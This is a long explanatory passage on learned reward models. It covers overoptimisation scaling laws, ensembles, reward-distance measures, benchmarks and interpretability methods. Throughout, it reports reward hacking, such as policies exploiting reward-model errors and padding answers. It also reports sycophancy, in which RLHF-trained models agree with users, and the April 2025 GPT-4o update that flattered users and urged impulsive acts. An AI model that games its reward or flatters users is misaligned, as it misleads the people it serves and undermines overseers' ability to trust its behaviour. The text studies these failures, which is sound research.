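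One possible reason is the range of segments that were compared. When the first agent trained for longer between rounds, it mostly ran well, so most comparisons were between two good segments. When it trained for less time, the segments ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts with random movements and needs a reward that guides it from bad running to good, but few comparisons from the longer-trained agents covered this stage. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the researchers did not find the same effect in a small grid world.

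Another experiment tested ensembles, groups of reward models like the three that Christiano and colleagues averaged. The agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The first agents rarely entered the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the reward there. As a result, a single network sometimes gave parts of the outer room a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents trained on such a reward did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

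With the average of five networks as the reward, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. Accidental high rewards tend to occur in different places in different networks, so averaging lowers them. If the five networks' errors were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be 1/√5, or about 45%, of that of one network's errors.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share. If five networks trained on the same comparisons all learn that longer answers are better, their average will reward length too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles with language models. Averaging brought limited improvements in those tests, according to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). A more cautious method uses the lowest score, so a response needs a high score from every network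 to be rated highly.

McKinney and colleagues accept that a fragile reward may not matter to someone who needs one working agent in one environment, because they can keep the agent and discard the reward. But they argue that a method that produces such a reward has learned a policy, and that calling its by-product a reward function is misleading. Anyone who wants to treat the learned reward as a description of what people prefer should first check whether it can train a second agent.

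### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimise a reward model before the true reward declines. Asking people would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

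They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest modelled reward. To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward followed these two curves:

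$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and the gold reward there is 1.0. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives d ≈ 3.16 and a gold reward of about 0.66. The modelled reward keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that number would not see the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

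Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before failing. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

The penalty for moving away from the original model, which Ziegler and colleagues had used to keep text coherent, did not change the gold reward at any given distance. It only made the policy settle sooner, so it worked like stopping training early. That is useful if the developer knows when to stop, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

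Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward, and found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fits them well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

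Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses. This peak grew in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%.

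This growth is extremely slow. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because growth proportional to ln M fitted the smallest model almost as well (99.0%).

Their theory explains why data become less valuable. Suppose that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Comparisons give information only about the responses they contain, at most 2M of them, and only a share p of these is relevant to any one prompt. The best of many such draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

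$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is ln 601, or about 6.4. Allowing a KL divergence far above 6.4 cannot raise this limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Developers can use the formula as a rough guide to how much optimisation their data can support, though they would have to estimate p, which is a stylised quantity.

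Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without training any policies, and they used no human labels. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The GPT-3 models they used could not do this, and neither study tested models that can.

Fresh comparisons can delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add βd ln k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

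Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward model and policy training, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The reward models became more robust, mostly in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. After four rounds, a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method they tested.

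### Length, agreement and confident style

In language models, the features that reward models overrate are often easy to identify. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Length may have indicated quality only within the range the labellers saw. It may also have correlated with something else they liked, such as informativeness, in which case padding would not improve an answer of any length.

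An obvious way to discourage a policy from exploiting a bias towards long answers is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested such a correction and found that it changed the balance between the KL divergence and answer quality, but did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy can still exploit other biases after a known one is corrected. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

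Agreement with the user is harder to correct, because people often like it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that RLHF made language models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, a tendency known as sycophancy. In 2023, they found that both human raters and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a truthful one. In such cases the reward model has learned the labels correctly, as it would have with the robot hand. Raters who cannot check a claim may also judge it by how well it is presented, which favours a confident style.

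Developers can also train reward models on counterexamples. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used a language model to describe which features a reward model favours, and picked out those that have little to do with quality. They then took pairs of responses that people had already compared and rewrote only the rejected one to add such a feature, for instance by making it longer without making it better. After checking that the preferred response was still better, they trained the reward model further on these pairs. To predict the choices correctly, the model has to stop relying on the added feature.

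This made reward models more robust on benchmarks for reward hacking and largely preserved their general ability to judge responses. However, judging benchmark responses correctly is easier than withstanding a policy that searches for new errors. The method also depends on someone first finding the bias and being able to tell whether a feature is irrelevant. Length and agreement with the user, for example, can be relevant, because some questions need a long answer and the user is sometimes right.

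### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

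OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a shorter note published a few days earlier, said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

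This account supports the view that the mix of reward signals contributed to the fault, but it does not isolate the cause. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal, and it said that memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not say that a reward model had misjudged what users like. The ratings may have accurately measured users' immediate approval, while the company wanted answers that served users well over time. Giving approval more weight would then produce sycophancy even without any modelling error.

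OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

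## Why is it hard to check a reward model that nobody can read?

Anyone who tests a reward model from the outside runs the same risk as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, since a test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to include. Bewley and Lecue give only a few sentences to their argument that people have to understand a learned reward in order to assess it. With the missing steps filled in, it goes like this:

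1. Nobody can compare the learned reward with the true objective, because nobody has written the true objective down.
2. People can compare the reward model's predictions with further choices, but the result holds only for the kind of behaviour they judged.
3. Training moves the agent away from that behaviour.
4. People who watch the trained agent can't tell a bad reward from bad learning, and they see only what it does in the situations they set up.
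5. An assessor therefore has to understand the reward function itself and how it will affect learning.
6. A neural network is very hard to understand in this way.

The first and last steps of this argument come from Bewley and Lecue, who write that without the true objective, alignment becomes a "fuzzy, multi-faceted judgement". The steps in between come mainly from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, who wanted better measurements rather than readable models. The argument's strength depends on how much developers can check without reading the model.

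### What a low test error guarantees

The usual check is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. The robot that moved its spoon behind a person's head had a reward model that predicted 97.6% of these comparisons correctly.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) relates a reward model's test error to a policy's regret, the gap between the policy's true return and the best policy's. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the test data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold a developer picks, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can meet it and still rate a very bad policy highest. This can happen when the data rarely contain what the bad policy does.

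Suppose an agent can bring about either outcome A, worth 1, or outcome B, worth 0. In the test data, A makes up 99.9% of cases and B 0.1%. A reward model that correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 2 has an average error of only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, yet an agent trained on it always chooses B, the worse outcome. If the test used pairs drawn from the same data, only about one pair in 500 would compare A with B, so 1,000 held-out comparisons would contain about two that could expose the mistake.

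A low enough average error would rule this failure out. The model can rank B at least as high as A only if its errors on the two outcomes add up to at least 1. Those errors raise the average least when they all fall on B, where they add 0.001, so any average error below 0.001 guarantees the right choice. But if B made up one case in a million, the average error would have to be below one in a million, and developers seldom know how rare the worst behaviour is in their data.

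Fluri and colleagues also proved that the usual penalty for moving away from an original model does not remove the problem. If the original model produces B 0.1% of the time and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy under the faulty reward and the penalty produces B about 96% of the time. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 0.3%, but a penalty that strong would suppress a rare good outcome just as much.

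Developers can also limit the damage from a faulty reward by stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids overoptimisation, but the rule doesn't show what is wrong with the reward.

### What people can learn by watching the agent

The main alternative to reading a reward model is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this test can make a correct reward look bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, or a wrong reward look good if its mistakes don't affect behaviour in the test environment.

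In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

A change in how reliably actions work can have a similar effect. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions for a three-by-three grid, one of which puts a penalty of 4 on a "cliff" beside the direct route. If every move succeeds, both functions have the same best policy. If the agent may slip, the best policy under the function with the penalty is a detour that loses 1 point but avoids the cliff. Someone who had watched only agents that never slip could have concluded that the two functions were equivalent.

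Watching an agent can sometimes separate a bad reward from bad learning, however. Tien and colleagues did this by comparing the learned rewards of a failing policy and a successful one. Anyone with an example of good behaviour can do the same, though preference learning is most useful for tasks where such examples are hard to get. Training new agents on a frozen reward, as McKinney and colleagues did, exposes further faults, but only in the environments where those agents train.

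### Different rewards that fit the same choices

Even with unlimited comparisons, several reward functions may still fit the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward is partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of functions but cannot single one out. This is harmless if every function in the set leads to the same behaviour, which depends on how the developer will use the reward.

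Suppose a delivery can arrive early, arrive on time or never arrive. One reward function gives these outcomes 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 10, 2 and 0. If people always choose the better of two outcomes, both functions predict every choice. Now suppose an agent has to choose between a slow road, which always gets the delivery there on time, and a shortcut, which gets it there early half the time and loses it the other half. The shortcut is worth 5 on average under both functions. The slow road is worth 6 under the first and 2 under the second, so an agent using the first function takes the slow road and an agent using the second takes the shortcut.

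People's mistakes can help distinguish the two functions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first predicts that 0.2% of people will prefer a lost delivery to an on-time one, and the second predicts 12%. With enough answers, the actual rate would show which is right. Skalse and colleagues proved that if people err exactly as the model assumes, unlimited comparisons of segments of any length determine the reward of every step possible in the environment. Under that assumption, noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones. But the result depends heavily on the form of the noise, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to match the model exactly.

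A more direct solution is to ask people to choose between gambles over complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent choices of this kind determine the reward except for its scale, its values on steps the agent can never reach, and shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

Such shaping doesn't change the agent's best behavior, but it can mislead someone who reads the reward function. For example, a van might drive to a depot, possibly wait there, and then deliver to a customer, with γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 10 for the delivery and 0 for everything else. Another gives 9 for reaching the depot, −1 for each step of waiting and 0 for the delivery. A van that never waits earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first function and 9 + 0 = 9 under the second. The returns also match for any length of wait, so comparing complete journeys can't distinguish the two functions.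 A person who read the second one might well conclude that the customer wanted the van at the depot.

Comparisons also contain no information about steps that are impossible in the training environment. If such a step becomes possible when the model is used, its reward depends on how the network happens to generalise. The problem is worse for rewards learned from demonstrations when the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues proved that the demonstrations then put essentially no constraint on the reward wherever actions have different effects in a new environment. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps.

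### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who test a learning method on a task with a known reward can compare the learned function directly with the true one. But they can't just subtract one from the other, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without affecting any decisions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out that two functions can also be numerically close but rank all policies in reverse order, if their rewards are tiny and opposite in sign.

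Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Lower-case letters describe the step in question, and capitals stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula takes the reward for a step, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state and adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new one. Any potential that a designer has added to the reward then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance from 0 to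 1:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The user who prefers A to B to C might value reaching these states at 2, 1 and 0, while the learned reward gives them 2, 0 and 1. If the coverage distribution includes all three states equally, the correlation between the two functions is 0.5 and the EPIC distance is also 0.5, even though the agent goes to A under both. If the distribution leaves out C, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because both functions rank A above B. EPIC can therefore find an error that watching the agent would miss, but only if the coverage distribution includes the states where the error lies.

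Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one. The moves used for the comparison came from an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They designed one reward, Mirage, to be deliberately misleading. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal.

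| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return after training | True return in a changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from simulated comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

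For the learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward correlated with good performance, even after the researchers moved the wall. But with random or expert coverage, Mirage measured closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons did, even though it produced the worst agents in the table. Only the mixed coverage revealed the problem, because agents that got around the wall and then wandered off sometimes came across the trap. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any black-box method can predict only what happens on the steps it tests.

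Comparing reward models over a broad range of steps can count errors that don't matter. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC, a method for comparing reward functions, evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Errors on steps the agent could never take are irrelevant.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret, but their limit grows with K, which measures how much more often any step occurs under the best policies than under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. In the grid world of hunger and thirst, which has 144 states and six actions, K can reach 124,416, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is very small.

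STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that take account of how the environment works. They treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the learned reward R̂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that the true loss from switching to π₂ is then limited by

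$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\Big(\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-\min_{\pi}J(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

J is a policy's average return under the true reward R, and U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a large drop in J. EPIC has neither property, because its limit depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can reach.

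In small random environments, researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, which should have been at 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The ranking was right, but a developer assessing a single reward model couldn't have interpreted its distance.

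Computing any of these distances requires a second reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. One substitute they suggest is a reference reward fitted to a very large set of human data. If that reference is within ε of the true reward, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus ε. But measuring ε requires the true reward, so in practice people have to assume a value for it.

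Gleave and colleagues also suggest training several models with different methods or data, grouping the similar ones, and trusting the larger groups more. Like averaging an ensemble, this fails if the models share an error. They add that someone could examine one model in a group with interpretability methods and extend some of the conclusions to the rest, but this again requires someone to read a model. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues uses human rankings in place of the reference, so it covers only behaviour that people have ranked.

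### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers of language models usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice.

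Benchmark scores do predict how well a reward model chooses among finished responses. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in a set of other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

The scores were much less useful for training. The researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good ones, provided they were built on the same base model as the policy and trained on similar kinds of prompts. Policies did much worse when either condition was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient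 for successful training, and advise developers to copy the method used to build a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

The difference fits the claim that training moves an agent away from the tested behaviour. Choosing the best of 16 responses keeps the policy close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, and the original model could easily have written any of the chosen responses. Training can move the policy much further from the original model.

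*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not always produce better policies, and that their vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train the same policy, both rewards rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

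On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but say it did so because the sympathetic reply used bullet points. Across the reward models tested, accuracy on the choices alone correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38). When a choice counted as correct only if its reasons were also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

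This result favours the view that assessors need to know why a reward model prefers something. But it comes from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to give better reasons. One language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and also judged whether the answers matched them. A reward model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its choice.

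Better benchmarks may predict more accurately how well a reward model will work in training, without anyone examining the reasons for its scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its results correlate significantly more strongly with the quality of trained policies than those of other benchmarks do.

### Objections to the argument

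A readable reward would not make the trained policy readable, because the policy is usually a neural network too. Developers would still have to test the policy, since its behaviour is what affects people. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to start with the reward. A learned reward is at once a model of what people prefer, a standard for the agent's behaviour, and the causal link between the two. If someone finds an error in the reward, they can correct it before any agent learns from it, and every agent later trained on that reward benefits.

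Human judgement is opaque as well. Organisations rely on experienced examiners and doctors who cannot fully explain their decisions, and check them by their results. This is riskier with a reward model, because a training algorithm can query it millions of times and find its mistakes, and a frozen model does not adjust when those mistakes are exploited. But the opacity of human judgement also exposes a weakness in the argument for reading reward models. Gleave and colleagues note that people may not be able to introspect on their own rewards for complex tasks. They would then have no list of their wishes to compare with a learned reward, and would have to recognise a wrong rule on seeing it. Experiments are needed to show how well people do this.

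The argument is also weaker when little is at stake. If one agent will work in one familiar environment, and its failures are visible and easy to undo, watching it may be enough. A reward that ranks B and C wrongly does no harm as long as A stays available. Behavioural tests are least adequate when the agent will meet situations that nobody can reproduce beforehand, or when even one failure would do too much harm, as in driving. In those cases, a readable function has an advantage over tests, because a person can work out its reward for a situation that has never occurred.

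## What can be found out by examining a trained reward network?

A neural network contains no rules that a person could apply to a new situation, but researchers can examine it after training. They can change its inputs and see how the reward changes, search for the inputs it scores highest, or trace a score through its layers. The resulting post hoc explanations may hold only for the examples studied, or may name a feature that accompanied a high score without causing it.

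Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, knew of no earlier work that had applied interpretability methods directly to a learned reward network. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a visitor being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but knows the destination. As agents become more capable, their policies may grow more complicated while the complexity of people's goals stays about the same.

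### Finding the inputs that matter

A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect a network's output most. The simplest kind uses the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. For an image, this is how much the reward would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map is made by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording the change in reward. Michaud and colleagues used derivatives for small grid images, where single pixels matter, and blurring for Atari screens. They used the maps to form hypotheses about what a network was doing, then tested these on counterfactual inputs, which were images they had made by hand.

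The researchers trained their networks on the true rewards instead of on preferences, so the networks should have been more accurate than most learned rewards. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners of a grid, and the network received an image from before each move and one from after it. Since the agent covers the goal on arrival, the correct calculation is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent is there in the second. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 when no goal was visible in that image and 0 otherwise, a rule that works in this environment.

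The hand-made images supported this guess. When the researchers removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put a goal in each corner and the agent on one of the goals, the reward was close to 0. With many goals, it was a large negative number.

This faulty rule was harmless in a new environment with two goals. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for other moves, while the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for other moves. Reaching a goal still earned the highest reward, so agents trained on either reward did almost equally well. But if the environment contained an object that deleted all the goals, the same network would reward an agent for going to that object.

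In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the network's rewards in Seaquest much noisier, and agents trained on them earned 540 points instead of 712. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, dropping from 1,746 points to 934, so the noisier rewards may not explain the decline.

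Saliency maps are a poor guide to how a reward network will affect an agent's behavior because they treat all changes in reward alike. Some large changes affect no decision, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods may miss faults and give developers a false sense of security.

Saliency maps are also easy to over-interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used them to explain the behaviour of trained agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to explore. Any guess drawn from a map then has to be tested, as the researchers did in the grid task with hand-made images that could have proved their guess wrong.

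### Simplifying a reward before showing it

A reward function may look complicated only because it contains shaping, which does not change the best policy. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove as much of the shaping as possible before plotting the function. They do this by adding another shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and searching for the potential Φ that makes the resulting reward, r′, as simple as possible. One of their measures of complexity is the average of ln(1 + |r′|), which is low when most rewards are zero. Another is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next.

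In the van example, the reward is 9 for reaching a depot, −1 for each step of waiting there and 0 for delivering to the customer, with γ = 0.9. The first measure, summed over these three kinds of step, is ln 10 + ln 2 + ln 1 = 3.00. A potential of −10 at the depot changes the rewards to 0, 0 and 10, which lowers the sum to ln 11 = 2.40 and makes it obvious that the delivery matters.

The simplest equivalent reward is not always the most informative. If the program can also give the van's starting point a potential, it can reach 0.69 with a reward of −1 for waiting and 0 for everything else, including the delivery. This reward ranks all policies in the same order, but a reader could not tell from it that a customer wanted a delivery. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing users several versions, each the simplest by a different measure.

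The researchers tested the method on ten-by-ten grids by disguising simple rewards with shaping. The program recovered rewards close to the originals, even when the shaping was random. It was much less successful with rewards learned from simulated preferences, which still looked noisy afterwards, with the goal only somewhat easier to see. In Mountain Car, a standard control task, the learned rewards became simpler but kept some noise. The researchers think this noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the program had removed all the noise from disguised versions of the true reward in that task.

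Jenner and Gleave judged these results by looking at the plots and did not test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better. They also point out that shaping affects learning, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from what the simplified one suggests.

### Scoring every possible short answer

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols. Nobody can test a reward model on every possible response, but testing it on every one-token response is feasible. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000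 tokens.

Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. One gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the other scored "freedom" highest. The first model's lowest-scored tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of computer code. Ordinary words for black people and gay people also appeared near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words were common in responses that labellers had rejected as unsafe, but they could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

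The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means that a model and the users put just under two thirds of all pairs in the same order. Two reward models typically agreed on just over three quarters of pairs. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models' average ranking, out of more than 7,000 items. Some disagreement is expected because the website's users are not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

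The researchers also tested whether the models score common words higher than rare ones. When they asked for the best thing ever, all ten models did. But common words are often positive, and after the researchers corrected for this, the effect was statistically significant in only two models. When they asked for the worst thing ever, the corrected effect was significant in eight.

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found ungrammatical jumbles of praise and emoji that one reward model scored very highly. A policy might learn to exploit such errors, but the usual penalty for moving away from the original model would discourage text this strange. The researchers did not train any policies, so they leave open how much these scores matter in practice.

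### Editing responses to change the ranking

Another way to explain why a reward model ranks one response above another is to edit the responses and see when the ranking changes. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o edit responses along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first picked out the relevant words, then rewrote the text around them to make the higher-scored response worse or the lower-scored one better. An edit that reverses the ranking, called a counterfactual, suggests that the attribute matters a lot, while one that leaves the ranking unchanged, called a semifactual, suggests that it matters less. The share of comparisons in which editing an attribute reverses the ranking shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute overall.

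These edits can reveal differences between models that make the same choice. In one example, two reward models ranked a response that withheld private information about a phone number's owner above one that tried to find it. One model reversed its ranking after edits to several attributes, including how relevant and how assertive the response was. The other reversed its ranking only after edits to sensitivity or informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's ranking had a better basis.

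The first test measured how often the method could produce an explanation, meaning edits to both responses that reversed their ranking. It succeeded in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short responses, and in 33% on a dataset of long responses. Two simpler ways of editing never exceeded 26%. The method can therefore usually produce an explanation when responses are short, but these figures don't measure whether the explanation is right.

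The training data provided a better check, because only one of the three reward models had been trained on a dataset about harmlessness. On comparisons from that dataset, harmlessness was among the attributes that model was most sensitive to, and its overall pattern of sensitivity differed from that of the other two. The researchers already knew that the models' training differed, so they could tell that the method had detected a real difference between them.

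The edits also exposed unexpected behaviour. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the same model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question. But it scored this response even higher after GPT-4o edited it to be disrespectful to the user. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also favoured disrespectful edits.

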